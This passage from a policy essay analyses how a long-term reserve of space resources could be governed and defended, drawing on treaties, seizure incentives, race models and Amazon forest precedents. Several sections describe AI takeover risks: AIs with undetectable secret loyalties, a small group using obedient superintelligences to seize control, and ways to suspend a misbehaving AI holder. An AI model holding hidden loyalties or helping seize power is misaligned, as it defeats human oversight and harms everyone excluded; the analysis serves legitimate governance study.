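The Artemis Accords, which contain no promise of a shared regime, have spread much faster than the Moon Agreement. On 26 January 2026, Oman became the 61st country to sign them (*Oman signed the Artemis Accords*, 2026). Nine more countries had signed by August, half as many as have joined the Moon Agreement since 1979.

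Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) found that critics of the Moon Agreement objected almost exclusively to the common heritage principle in Article 11, and they considered most of the criticism unjustified. But a country that expected to mine the Moon would have reason to hesitate, because it would have to promise to share the benefits before knowing the terms, and then negotiate those terms with many countries that could not mine anything.

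The veil of ignorance did not help much, because by 1979 everyone knew which two countries were ahead. In 1971 the Soviet Union had itself asked the United Nations to prepare a treaty on the Moon, as Dula recounts in a law journal article on the draft, but it never joined the resulting Moon Agreement. That agreement stated a principle for sharing but left the size of each share to be decided later. A treaty that fixed the shares first, and left only their uses for later, would at least let each government know what it would receive.

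The Moon Agreement applies only within the solar system, so it would not govern anything beyond it even if every state joined. Most proposals would divide the solar system first, and almost everything they would reserve lies outside it.

### Everyone, or only the strongest

In *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, Ternier compares two models for managing resources that people might mine near the Earth within fifty years. One is the International Seabed Authority, the UN-linked body that regulates deep-sea mining. The philosopher James Schwartz proposed the other, which would give states mining rights they could transfer to one another, modeled on how the International Telecommunication Union manages the geostationary orbit. Ternier prefers the seabed model because giving states such rights could encourage them to treat space resources as national property.

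Who holds the rights matters even more for a reserve. If every state held transferable rights to distant galaxies, the division would already have happened, and rich states could start buying out poor ones. An authority that kept all the rights would avoid this, but it would have to be able to refuse its own members.

A consortium would have less trouble agreeing and more power to enforce what it agreed. *Carving up the future* gives the example of Spain and Portugal, which finished negotiating the partition of the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no maps, and Columbus insisted until he died that he had reached Asia. They moved this fast partly because they left out everyone else with an interest, including the people who lived there. A consortium that held the reserve could exclude others in the same way unless its charter gave them a vote or a guaranteed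 share.

It might also have only one member whose consent mattered. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. Parrack and Davidson think this could affect a bargain between the United States and China even without a space race. China would have good reason to seek a formal veto before American dominance in launches made one hard to get.

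The reserve could also end up with a holder that nobody chose. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that whichever company, country or joint project controls superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government. The project has to decide whom its AI will obey. Even if it writes a constitution for the AI, its board would probably have the final say where the text was unclear or needed changing. If superintelligence is powerful enough to control the world, that board would also control the reserve, regardless of any treaty on space.

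MacAskill therefore favours a joint project, even one limited to the United States and a handful of allies, or a national project with power spread widely inside the country. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have some leverage, because they supply essential parts of the chip industry and new factories take a long time to build. They could ask for seats on the board, which would give them a say over space. They would have to ask early, since their leverage would shrink as others learned to make the same parts.

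### Trustees for future people

Most of the people with an interest in the reserve do not exist yet. The Moon Agreement requires "due regard" for the interests of present and future generations, but names no one who could complain on behalf of future generations. A trust could hold the reserve for them. Its trustees would control the reserve but could not use it for themselves, and a guardian could sue the trustees on behalf of future generations.

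Trusts can also include spendthrift clauses, which the LessWrong reply to *AI 2040* mentions. These prevent beneficiaries from selling or pledging what a trust will later pay them. A similar clause could stop people from selling their claims on future releases from the reserve. Without one, investors might buy up those claims cheaply and then campaign for the reserve to open while they were alive to profit.

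Future people would want different things, so a guardian could not decide simply by asking what they want. Someone who might live around a star opened in the next century would benefit from moving quickly, while someone who might live there a million years later would benefit from careful rules. The decision also affects which of them will exist. The founders would have to tell the guardian how to weigh these interests, which means settling some of the philosophical questions that the reserve was supposed to leave open.

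The greater weakness is that ordinary trusts depend on a state. If a trustee steals the money, a court can order its return and appoint a new trustee, and the police can enforce the order. A trust that held most of the reachable universe would need a court with that kind of power over it, and whoever controlled the court would be the real holder of the reserve.

### An AI with a fixed mandate

An AI holding the reserve would not retire, and copies of it could keep the same instructions for millions of years. Forethought proposes a nightwatchman on every probe, but says that no government today should have the surveillance powers such a machine would need, because tools built to find terrorists can also find dissidents. Forethought is more hopeful about future AI, which it expects people will probably be able to confine to a precisely defined task.

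A holder's task is harder to define than a guard's. A guard has to recognise unauthorised probes, but a holder also has to decide whether people have reflected enough, or whether a vote to open the reserve was fair. If the founders left these matters to the AI's judgement, they would not really have fixed its mandate, but if they tried to spell out every condition, they would probably get some wrong.

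If people could vote to update the AI holding the reserve, as Forethought proposes for its nightwatchmen, someone would have to organise the vote and certify the result, and the AI would be carrying out the decisions of whoever did so. If nobody could update it, the founders would in effect hold the reserve for ever.

One compromise would be to let people suspend the AI but not redirect it. A court or a panel of governments could then stop a misbehaving AI without gaining the power to give galaxies to its allies. While the AI was suspended, only a ban would protect the reserve, so an attacker might try to trigger a suspension just before launching.

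### When the mandate runs out

MacAskill recommends that a mandate lapse unless people renew it. Those who want to keep it must then assemble a majority, whereas under a permanent treaty that burden falls on those who want a change. MacAskill thinks temporary mandates make most sense where people do not yet know what the right decision is, as with the use of space resources and the rights of AIs. Whether a mandate expires matters more with advanced AI, which could enforce a commitment indefinitely, whereas earlier regimes eventually weakened or fell.

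Jefferson thought laws should expire with each generation. His view is an argument against a permanent holder of the reserve, but a stronger one against dividing everything now, because a holder makes later people wait, whereas an early division gives away what they might have wanted to decide about.

Intelsat, MacAskill's example of a temporary arrangement that worked, gave the American company Comsat 61% of the votes under its interim agreements of 1964. Later talks reduced American power through permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973 and capped each member's share of the votes at 40%.

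The interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so nobody could shut down the network by refusing to sign. Every member also wanted the satellites to keep working. A reserve provides no such service, so if its terms lapsed, most people would notice nothing at first, and whoever was ready to launch would gain a great deal.

Repeated renewal is also risky. Suppose that the members must renew the holder's mandate every 20 years, and that space becomes a free-for-all if they fail. A thousand-year wait would take about 50 renewals. If each had a 99% chance of success, the chance that all succeeded would be 61%. To keep the total risk of a lapse below 25%, the limit on seizure in the earlier worked example, each renewal could have at most about a 0.57% chance of failing. Terms of 200 years would need only about five renewals, each of which could have a 5.6% chance of failing, but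 a bad holder could stay in place for two centuries.

A treaty without an expiry date avoids this danger but is itself a form of lock-in. If the holder turned out to be corrupt, or people concluded that the reserve had been a mistake, those who benefited from it could refuse every change.

The drafters can soften the dilemma by choosing what happens when a renewal fails, though every default gives someone a reason to make it fail:

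- **A free-for-all.** The country with the best rockets gains. If it expected to take 60% of the reserve in a race, it would not renew terms that promised it 20%.
- **The old terms continue until new ones replace them.** This is what Intelsat did. Anyone who likes the old terms can stall the talks, and a temporary holder may become permanent.
- **The reserve opens in shares agreed beforehand.** Nobody can win a larger share by blocking renewal, but impatient members may block it to get theirs sooner.
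- **The ban continues under a caretaker.** The caretaker can stop launches but cannot release or use anything. This gives the least reward for blocking renewal, provided that the caretaker is strong enough to enforce the ban.

The last default separates the holder's term from the reserve's. A treaty could require the holder to seek renewal every 20 years, appoint a caretaker if renewal failed, and divide the reserve into agreed shares on a distant date. The founders would still bind later people to that date and those shares, but a bad holder could lose its powers without anyone gaining part of the reserve as a result.

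### Whether a long wait needs a world government

Hanson doubts that any institution could keep a long reflection going without dominating everyone. Many small choices tend to push in the same direction and can add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would therefore require control over much of ordinary life. Hanson thinks this would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and that it would deserve to be called "world government".

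Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, adds that the institutions would have to be authoritarian, since they would have to stop people from acting in their own interests. Such institutions would find it hard to tolerate open resistance, because one group that resisted could make the irreversible change everyone else was trying to postpone.

Hanson also thinks the reflection might never end. People who grew up in an unchanging world would get used to it, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever. This could happen even under voting rules that sound reasonable. If three-quarters of the 193 members of the United Nations had to approve the opening of the reserve, any 49 of them could block it, and the 49 least populous together have well under 1% of the world's people.

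Ord does not want the world to become one country, because he fears this could lead to global totalitarianism or make bad values permanent. He would prefer "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to keep humanity safe. But in a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord lists genetic improvements to human biology among the bold steps that should wait. A few light rules could not prevent those everywhere for centuries, so Hanson's reading is defensible.

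In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant suggests banning only changes that are impossible to reverse, and allowing those that are just very hard to reverse. Another objects that reversibility always depends on how much people are prepared to spend, and that hardly anything except extinction is truly irreversible. This is a good objection to a general ban on irreversible change, but it has much less force against a ban on interstellar launches, because nobody can recall a probe that does not respond to commands, or catch one that is already travelling as fast as any pursuer could.

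Other participants defend the long reflection as the lesser evil. They argue that people could probably live with a static society, since most past societies changed very slowly, and that it would be better than destruction by AI or a future in which competition eroded human values. Hanson replies that even an unregulated society of copied minds would be better than a reflection that never ended. People who are comfortable with a static society would also have little reason to end it, which makes his fear of a permanent reflection more plausible.

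Critics also argue that the plan may defeat itself because, according to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, making the world safe enough for reflection would require many of the irreversible decisions that the reflection was supposed to inform. Appointing a powerful holder could be one of them. A reserve with a weak caretaker and a fixed opening date would require fewer such decisions than a world government, but it would still require some.

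*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a society without growth or competition would also get worse at thinking. Groups that misunderstand the world lose out in trade and war. Without that pressure, ideas could spread because they were pleasant to believe or because doubters were afraid to speak. If nobody could get richer except at someone else's expense, people would use moral arguments mainly to demand a larger share. The essay concludes that people should reflect while they expand, not before. Handing out a first share would partly allow this, since it leaves room for growth and competition.

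People may also be easier to restrain from settling distant galaxies than from pursuing other things they want. One critic in the forum discussion thinks no government could hold back a cure for ageing for a thousand years, because too many people would want it for themselves. But the critic allows that society might be able to delay technologies that are very expensive and bring no clear personal benefit. For most people, settling a galaxy they could never visit would fit that description.

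Hanson himself accepts that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" to think about especially important decisions. A reserve that banned only launches beyond the solar system, and opened on a fixed date, would come close to meeting those limits. The holder would still have to watch everyone whose share of the Sun's output was large enough to power a launch. A treaty could make monitoring easier by leaving the solar collectors to a few large operators, but those operators could then launch whole fleets.

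## Why someone would seize the reserve and what could deter it

However carefully a holder watches for launches, some people may decide that the reserve is worth a gamble. Suppose ten parties each own 1% of reachable space and the other 90% is in reserve. One of them considers taking it. Success would give that party 91%, and failure would leave it with nothing. If p is the chance of success and W is the share the party expects to end up with by waiting, seizure pays when:

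p × 91% > W

A party that expects nothing more from the reserve has a W of 1%, so an attempt to seize it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 1.1%. If a treaty promises the party a tenth of the reserve later, W rises to 10% and the chance of success has to exceed about 11%.

Those figures assume that a party values every galaxy equally. The table also gives the minimum chance for parties that value each additional galaxy less than the one before. The logarithmic column again measures value in tenfold steps above humanity's present power use, and assumes that a failed attempt would leave the party at that level.

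| Part of the reserve promised to the ten parties | Seizure pays above (value in proportion) | Seizure pays above (square root) | Seizure pays above (logarithm) | Share of all space still unpromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 10% | 94% | 90% |
| Half | 6% | 25% | 96% | 45% |
| All | 11% | 33% | 97% | 0% |

A government whose satisfaction followed the logarithmic scale would leave the reserve alone unless it was almost sure to win, whatever the treaty promised. The promise matters most to parties that want as many galaxies as possible. But it also settles part of what the reserve was meant to leave undecided, and promising the whole reserve to the ten parties would leave nothing for claimants the treaty overlooked.

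If the first share is only the solar system, promising each party a share of the reserve matters much more. Each party would own about one part in 10²² of the total, and a party that valued all galaxies equally would attempt seizure at almost any chance of success. Even on the logarithmic scale, seizure would be worth attempting if the chance of success were above 36%. Promising each party a tenth of the reserve would raise that threshold to 97%.

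Ten equally strong parties in an all-out fight would each have about a 10% chance of winning, just under the 11% needed to make fighting worthwhile when the treaty promises everything to the group. A party with a 15% chance would still fight unless the treaty raised its total share to almost 14%. That would reward strength and give every party a reason to become stronger before the talks. *AI 2040* raises the same concern, according to its critics.

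Equal promises also deter coalitions less well than single parties. If six of the ten parties seized the reserve together and split it equally, each would end up with 16%. They would prefer seizing the reserve to the promised 10% only if their chance of success were above 62.5%, but six parties fighting four might well have that chance.

### Forms of seizure

**Gradual encroachment** avoids the all-or-nothing gamble. Suppose the treaty has promised the reserve to all ten parties, and one of them takes a thousandth of it. Each of the other nine loses 0.009% of the total, which is less than a hundredth of what it already owns. None of them would risk a war over that, so the first party could soon take another thousandth.

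The promised shares make a milder penalty possible. If an offender took part of the reserve, the holder could deduct twice that amount from the offender's later share. Encroachment would then be unprofitable if the holder caught more than half of all breaches. After 50 penalties for breaches of this size, however, the offender would have no promised share left to deduct from.

Encroachment may look like ordinary business at first. Jordan Stone, who would ban interstellar travel for now, imagines an asteroid-mining company that builds solar panels to power its mines and uses the mined material to build more panels. Stone noted that Google was already working on solar-powered computing in space and that Elon Musk was discussing thousands of AI satellites. Gough (2026), in *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX has since won approval for Starmind, a system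 of another million satellites in low Earth orbit.

Those satellites would not breach any of the proposed reserves. Even if each collected a megawatt, together they would supply less than a tenth of the power humanity uses today, and their output would have to double about 49 times to equal the Sun's. But a rule against taking over the Sun would have to set a limit somewhere between their output and the Sun's, and each doubling would look much like the one before.

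**Open seizure** becomes attractive when someone's chance of success suddenly rises. The AI Futures Project thinks that if AI companies race and manage to make their AIs obedient, a tiny group, or even one person, could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. If that gave the group a 90% chance of taking the reserve, and it valued every galaxy equally, it would refuse any treaty that gave it less than 82% of the total. No reasonable promise could deter such a group, so others would have to prevent anyone from getting that far ahead.

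**Pre-emptive seizure** comes from fear of what others will do. Suppose a party has been promised a tenth of the reserve but thinks there is an even chance that someone else will take the reserve first. Its expected share falls from 10% to 5.5%, and the threshold above which seizure is worthwhile falls from 11% to 6%. If the party starts preparing to seize the reserve, its rivals become more afraid and have more reason to prepare too. They could all end up fighting over a reserve that each would have preferred to leave alone.

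In a Nautilus essay, Phil Torres argues that settling space could make human extinction more likely. The argument draws on the work of the political scientist Daniel Deudney, evolutionary biology and theories of how states behave without a common authority. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that such scepticism could delay or prevent a good future in space. A reserve could reduce the danger by keeping rivals from spreading, but because it would be so large, they would also have reason to fear losing it.

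Forethought suggests a way for rivals to build trust before superintelligence arrives. The United States could pledge to limit how much new power generation it builds each year and keep its word, and China could then do the same. Power stations are hard to hide, so a country that cheated one year would lose the other's cooperation the next. This could reduce fear and gradual encroachment, but it would do less to prevent open seizure, because someone who took everything would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

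**Seizure by the holder** is the hardest form to deter, since the holder may already command the strongest fleet. Forethought cites an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how AI could help someone take over a government. AIs might obey a leader instead of an institution, or have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. A small group might also keep the most useful AI abilities for itself. Someone could take over a fleet of trustee probes in the same ways, and a secret loyalty might not become apparent until the probes were millions of light-years away.

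To make takeovers harder, Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, training AIs to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and restricting what even senior executives can access. The founders of a reserve could do all this before the probes left. After that, they could not inspect most of the fleet, and the holder would have little to fear from anyone at home.

### What a race would burn

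If a ban failed and several parties launched at once, they might burn part of the reserve as fuel before anyone could use it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models what happens when nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems and whoever lands first keeps them. Colonists settle at a star, grow for a while and then send out "seeds" to found more colonies. The number of new colonies each one founds is:

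New colonies = resources available for seeds ÷ (cost of a seed × seeds launched for each one that survives)

At the very front of the expansion, this number is one. If it were two, a colony that left a little sooner or spent more on faster seeds could still found one successor, and would get ahead of the rest. Its descendants would become the new front, and others would have to copy them to keep up. The process would stop only when the colonies at the front were spending everything on the next jump, whatever their founders had wanted.

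Hanson compares a rush to colonize space with a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists racing each other could ruin the most convenient resources, but they would ignore anything that took too long to exploit, which might include most of a star's light and mass.

Hanson's model requires many generations of independent colonies with different aims, and he acknowledges that it leaves out possible coordination between them. His later paper *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) argues that behaviour on the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A reserve is an attempt at that coordination.

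Under the conditions Hanson models, colonists who want to stay at the front do not leave home in earnest until growth there begins to slow. Until then, most people would get more from investing at home. At one doubling a year, humanity would be using the Sun's whole output after about 45 years, so the pressure to break a ban on interstellar launches would be greatest around then.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that a race would waste much. Sandberg assumes that engineers can turn matter into energy without loss. If a group makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them, their speed is:

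v = c√(1 − f²)

A group that puts half its resources into probes can launch them at 87% of the speed of light. A group with twice the resources needs only a quarter of them to build the same probes, and can launch them at 97%. Higher speeds take more fuel, which colonists can get by settling a larger region first. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, even if each probe needed 100 million times as much energy as at 87% of light speed, the fuel would come from a region only 464 times as wide. The solar system alone could supply the fuel for the slower launches.

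Hanson and Sandberg reach different conclusions partly because they assume different journeys. Hanson's colonists make many short jumps, which gives the fastest of them time to take over the frontier. Sandberg's probes fly straight to distant galaxies, so there are few generations in which this could happen. But Sandberg finds two situations in which racers might use up almost any amount of resources. They might send huge numbers of probes through thick dust, or, if their probes already fly as fast as they can survive, launch more of them in the hope that one gets through first.

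Forethought also considers it very unclear how much a race would waste. In the worst case, it expects a race to favour "locust" values, those of groups that want only to acquire and consume resources. Sandberg warns that settlers beyond the reach of enforcement could lose a great deal by fighting, or by using energy early that would be worth far more once the universe is colder. Bennett and colleagues dispute that energy gains value as the universe cools.

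Expecting waste could discourage a party from trying to seize the reserve. If the race burned half the reserve, the winner would end up with 46% of the total instead of 91%. A party promised a tenth of the reserve would then need a 22% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile, twice as high as before. But this would not deter a group that cared only about spreading, because it would not regard the fuel burned in the race as wasted.

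### The solar system as the point of control

Every expedition from Earth has to start in the solar system, so whoever controls the Sun's energy might decide who leaves. Stone describes three stages at which one party could take control of the long-term future. It could dominate the Earth with superintelligence or self-replicating machines, the solar system with a Dyson swarm, or the galaxy by reaching most of its stars first. Stone guesses about 70% of the outcome will be settled in the first stage and 30% in the second, with almost nothing in the third.

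To explain why the Sun matters more than the nearest stars, Stone imagines one party sending a craft to Alpha Centauri while another surrounds the Sun with collectors. Lasers near the Earth propel the craft and later help it brake. The second party grows strong enough to block the lasers, so the craft can't slow down enough and flies past its destination.

Stone expects whoever starts building collectors first to have a large advantage, because collectors power the mines that supply material for more collectors. In Stone's model, the collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years. If the first party had invested $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also put collectors between the Sun and a rival's. That might set off a race into ever closer orbits, until the materials could no longer withstand the heat.

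One commenter on Stone's essay argued that anybody able to build self-copying factories in space could also build them on Earth, so every power with the technology would start growing at once. In the commenter's view, a one-year delay would be disastrous, so nobody would accept one. The commenter also thought Stone's estimate of 20 to 60 years for building the swarm was too long. If a million-ton mining colony doubled every month, it would take only about four years to grow the roughly 100-trillion-fold needed to match Mercury's mass. Stone accepted that the estimate was a personal opinion and that the five-year construction time behind such calculations was extremely conservative.

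Another commenter suspected that economies could grow so much on Earth that one country would dominate before anyone needed the Sun. Stone agreed this was possible but thought a leader in space might gain further advantages by shutting others out or defending what it had reached first. If the commenter is right, a treaty on space would do little to protect the reserve unless something else prevented domination on Earth.

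A more sceptical reader pointed out that most of the necessary technology does not exist, and compared today's researchers in the field to a medieval blacksmith looking at a modern battery factory. Closing that gap quickly would take a project larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret. The reader also doubted that one party could dominate permanently, because sending power across planetary distances is difficult and radiation damages equipment.

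The contest over access to space may begin near Earth. In a podcast for Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could use its lead in rockets to lock its rivals out of space, as well as the missile interceptors it plans to put in orbit. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites, dazzling or damaging them with ground-based lasers, or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to exclude others but hold back from using it. But a rival that did not trust this restraint to last would have a reason to act before the interceptors were ready.

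### Detecting a launch

Inspectors might not notice a rival's collectors at first. Stone points out that they could be only millimetres thick and almost invisible from Earth edge-on. A company could also build them on the far side of the Sun, or claim they were only meant to power a mine. Stone thinks there is about a 20% chance that someone could hide a project this way, and thinks it would not stay hidden for long.

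A single illegal launch would be easier to hide in a rich solar system than in a poor one. Launching a pair of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ watts if the energy use were spread over a year. That is several times the power humanity uses today, so no one could hide it now. But it would be less than 1% of the usable power from one person's equal share of the Sun, and inspectors would have to find it among eight billion such shares. Inspectors would do better to watch the launchers and the material for the probes, since each probe weighs nearly 15 tons.

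A drawback of openness is that it favors the strongest group. In Sandberg's model, if everyone can see what everyone else is doing, the group with the most resources always wins, because it can match any rival's plan and still launch faster. A weaker group might therefore think its only hope was to leave early and in secret. Inspections would prevent that but leave the strongest group's advantage intact. The parties would also need to limit how much of the Sun's power any one group could control, because otherwise the group that most needed watching would also be the hardest to punish.

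Punishment at home might deter the strong groups. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, countries enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the others' AI computers. Countries could threaten each other's solar collectors in the same way, since these are large, fragile and hard to hide. A country with cities and industry to protect would take such threats seriously, but they would not deter someone who had copied their own mind onto a probe and wanted nothing more from the solar system.

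### Catching someone who has left

A pursuer can overtake a slower fugitive only if the destination is far enough away. If the fugitive travels at v₁ and the pursuer leaves d years later at v₂, the pursuer draws level after:

Distance = d ÷ (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) light-years, with speeds as fractions of light speed

A pursuer that left ten years late at 99% of the speed of light would catch a fugitive travelling at 95% after about 235 light-years, and one travelling at 98% after about 970. In either case, the fugitive would reach any star closer than that distance before being caught.

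Pursuers might also do better by stopping on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources sends probes to a target 200 light-years away, and they arrive after 240 years. A weaker group flying straight there would take about 360 years. If it first settled nearby stars and used their resources for a faster launch, it could arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it would have to spend at least seven years gathering resources, but no more than 40.

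That strategy affects how large the first share should be. If the first share includes nearby stars, their owners can legally build up the means to seize everything beyond them. If those stars are in the reserve, nobody can legally gain this advantage, but that restriction also applies to the pursuers. Sandberg notes that the stronger group could prevent the manoeuvre by claiming the nearby stars first, which gives it a reason to break the ban there too.

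### Attack and defence between stars

The outcome on arrival depends on whether a star system is easier to take or to hold. Stone thinks that once both sides have collectors around their stars, an attacker would need about five times the defender's resources to win, and perhaps 20 times. A cloud of debris around the system could absorb the first shots and alert the defenders, who could then move their equipment. They could probably repair damage with fewer resources than the attacker would need to inflict it from many light-years away. An attacker 100 light-years away would also aim using information a century old and wait another century to learn whether the strike had worked, by which time the defenders might have rebuilt everything.

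An attacker who destroyed the collectors would still have to occupy the system, and the defenders might have ships waiting outside it. But a strong defence takes a lot of resources to maintain. Stone expects every system to need constant surveillance and a permanent debris field, since a laser beam or a burst of particles could otherwise arrive without warning. Radiation also kills people much more easily than it disables machines, so an attack might kill all of a system's human inhabitants even if the system itself survived.

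New settlements are much weaker. Stone supposes that it would take around 20 years to build even a primitive swarm, and that fights between spacecraft before then would strongly favour the attacker. This gives pursuers a second chance, because even if they were no faster than the fugitive, they would arrive only as many years behind it as they had left. A fleet that launched within ten years might reach the settlement before it could defend itself, but one that left 50 years late probably would not. The outcome could depend on how long it takes to detect a launch and agree on a response.

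If defenders have a strong advantage over attackers, an empty reserve is more tempting, because whoever settles it first can expect to keep what they take. The same advantage protects a reserve that trustees already occupy, if they have enough energy. If Stone's ratio of five to one is right, a trustee that ran on one star and left the rest of its galaxy alone could lose to an intruder who had developed six. To avoid this, the trustee would have to stop settlers early or start using the stars it was supposed to conserve.

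Sandberg suggests another defence, in which a civilisation that can turn matter into energy threatens to burn everything it owns rather than surrender it. An invader would use up resources getting there and gain none, so invasion would make sense only for someone who wanted something else. An owner could plausibly make that threat. A trustee could make it too, but carrying it out would destroy the galaxy it was keeping for later people, and a false alarm might be enough to trigger the destruction.

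## What has happened to reserves on Earth

No one has yet kept a reserve in space, so predictions of how one would fare have to rely on models. But governments have kept forests, seabed and Antarctica out of private ownership for decades. None of these reserves has had to last as long as one in space might, but some have already lost a good deal of what they were meant to protect.

### Forest that no one has assigned

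The closest thing on Earth to the proposed reserves is the undesignated public forest of the Brazilian Amazon. It belongs to the federal and state governments, which have not yet decided what it is for. Lopes (2025) explains in *Lack of Land Allocation Leaves 56 Million Hectares Vulnerable in the Amazon* that a 2006 law obliges governments to assign these forests to conservation or sustainable use, for instance as Indigenous territory or a logging concession. Nearly two decades later, 56 million hectares, an area larger than Spain, were still unassigned. Paulo Moutinho of IPAM, a Brazilian research institute, told Lopes that the main obstacle is political. State governments in particular see the forest as an asset for mining, soy or cattle.

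Land grabbers take this forest using a register that Brazil set up to protect it. Landowners have to declare their boundaries online so that officials can check whether they obey the forest law. They get a provisional registration at once, and a state agency is supposed to verify it later. *Untitled public forestlands threaten Amazon conservation* (Moutinho and Azevedo-Ramos, 2023) reports that agencies had verified fewer than 1% of 6.6 million entries by 2022. A land grabber can therefore register public forest as a private farm, clear it, put cattle on it and sell it. Buyers and even banks have treated the registration as a title.

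*Lawless land in no man's land* (Azevedo-Ramos, Moutinho and colleagues, 2020) counted 11.6 million hectares of these registrations, 23% of the undesignated forest then on record. *Election year raises concerns about unallocated Amazon forests* (Subtil, 2026) put the figure at about 31 million hectares by June 2026, or 55% of the 56 million. Only about 2.1 million of the registered hectares had lost their trees, so most claimants seem to be betting that a later government will recognise their claims.

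Such bets sometimes succeed. Carrero et al., in *Land grabbing in the Brazilian Amazon*, found that, on one stretch of the frontier, changes in the law by 2017 had legalised 4.2% of the land illegally claimed in 2014. They expected planned changes to legalise at least 10% of the area.

Actual clearing has fallen steeply. The first two rows of the table use satellite data for August-to-July years from Silvestrini, Alencar and colleagues (2025), *O Raio-X da Redução do Desmatamento na Amazônia*. The last row uses Subtil's figure, for which clearing may have been measured slightly differently.

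| Period | Undesignated forest cleared | Share of 56 million hectares lost per year | Loss over a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,968 km² | 1 in 141 | 51% |
| 2024 | 1,597 km² | 1 in 351 | 25% |
| January 2025 to April 2026 | 833 km² | about 1 in 900 | 11% |

In the earlier worked example, a reserve that had to wait a century could tolerate an annual risk of seizure of about one in 350. In 2024, land grabbers cleared almost exactly that share of the undesignated forest, despite satellite monitoring and the government's efforts to stop them.

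Undesignated forest may differ from other land in ways that affect clearing, so these totals do not show that the missing designation causes it. Private land accounted for 78% of the Brazilian forest lost to farming between 1985 and 2018, and undesignated land for 19%, but private land may be closer to roads and markets. In *Land tenure drives Brazil’s deforestation rates across socio-environmental contexts* (2022), Pacheco and Meyer matched undesignated parcels with other kinds of parcels that were similar in factors known to influence deforestation. On average, undesignated status increased deforestation by 12.4% to 23.2%, depending on the kind of land they compared it with, and the difference was smallest for private land.

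In repeat tests for particular regions and periods, undesignated land did worse in 141 of 196 comparisons and better in six, with no clear difference in the other 49. Matching can correct only for differences that researchers can measure, so it would miss a local politician who shelters land grabbers. But a result this consistent across such different places is hard to attribute to unmeasured differences alone.

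This evidence is awkward for supporters of a reserve because it suggests that dividing land among private owners can protect it better than leaving it to a later decision with no one in charge. But the same study found that conservation areas reduced deforestation more reliably than private ownership did, and that privatising them would probably increase deforestation. The evidence therefore favours a reserve with a stated purpose and a holder over a bare ban.

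Designating land for a purpose protects it only if the government is willing to enforce the designation. Clearing fell in every category of land between 2022 and 2024. According to a report covered by Neves (2026) in *Amazônia em jogo*, the decline was due to enforcement and could be undone by a change of government. President Lula's re-election on 25 October 2026 removed the immediate danger of such a change, but Butler (2026) lists remaining threats in *Brazil’s post-election challenge*. Designated land is also at risk. More than 500 people recently invaded an Indigenous territory in Pará that is home to an isolated people, and the government sent a federal force for 180 days, according to Mongabay's *Brazil deploys national security force to Indigenous territory following invasion* (2026).

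The federal government now wants to shrink the undecided area. A presentation by Lima, the environment ministry's secretary for controlling deforestation, lists 15 million hectares for designation. Brazil had already assigned 24 million hectares to protected areas and Indigenous lands in the 2000s, which Moutinho and Azevedo-Ramos partly credit for the sharp fall in deforestation between 2005 and 2012.

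### Parks that governments took back

Protected areas stay protected only as long as lawmakers want them to. Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, searched legal archives in the United States and the Amazonian countries and added records from elsewhere. They found that 73 countries had weakened protected areas 3,749 times between 1892 and 2018. Governments loosened the rules in 2,705 cases, shrank the protected area in 698 and abolished it in 346. They removed about 520,000 square kilometres from protection, or very roughly 2.6% of the land protected in 2018.

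Mining, dams, roads, farming and other industrial uses accounted for 62% of the cases with a known cause. Another 28% involved local people who needed or claimed the land. Some of these changes corrected an injustice, for example by restoring the rights of people whom a park had displaced. Opening part of a reserve in space could be similarly hard to judge, because later people might have good reasons that its founders had not considered.

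The count can overstate or understate how much protection has been lost. Of the 269 American cases, 186 came from a single 2016 rule that allowed Native American tribes to gather plants in national parks, a much smaller change than opening a park to mining. But researchers find more cases wherever they search properly, so the global total is a minimum. The known cases affect 3,048 protected areas, a little over 1% of the world's total, while systematic searches found that governments had weakened 12% of areas in the Amazonian countries, 20% of those on land in Australia and 43% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Most of the dated cases are from after 2000, but there were also far more parks by then, so this does not prove that each park has become less secure.

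The historical record is more useful for showing how protection fails. Supporters of oil drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge made 114 unsuccessful proposals over 30 years before Congress approved drilling in 2017. A reserve in space that a simple vote could open would face the same repeated attempts.

In 89% of the cases, one legal act weakened several protected areas at once. Golden Kroner and colleagues suggest that lawmakers should have to debate such changes separately from other policies, and that removing protection should require approval from at least as high a level of government as creating it did. A treaty on space could require a separate decision for each region, so that nobody could open the whole reserve with one clause in an unrelated agreement.

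In Brazil, parks that had already lost more forest were more likely to shrink or disappear. Encroachment can therefore make a government more willing to remove legal protection, because it gives up little when ranchers have already cleared the land. If a treaty let the holder trade away parts of the reserve that intruders had damaged, intruders would have a reason to damage them.

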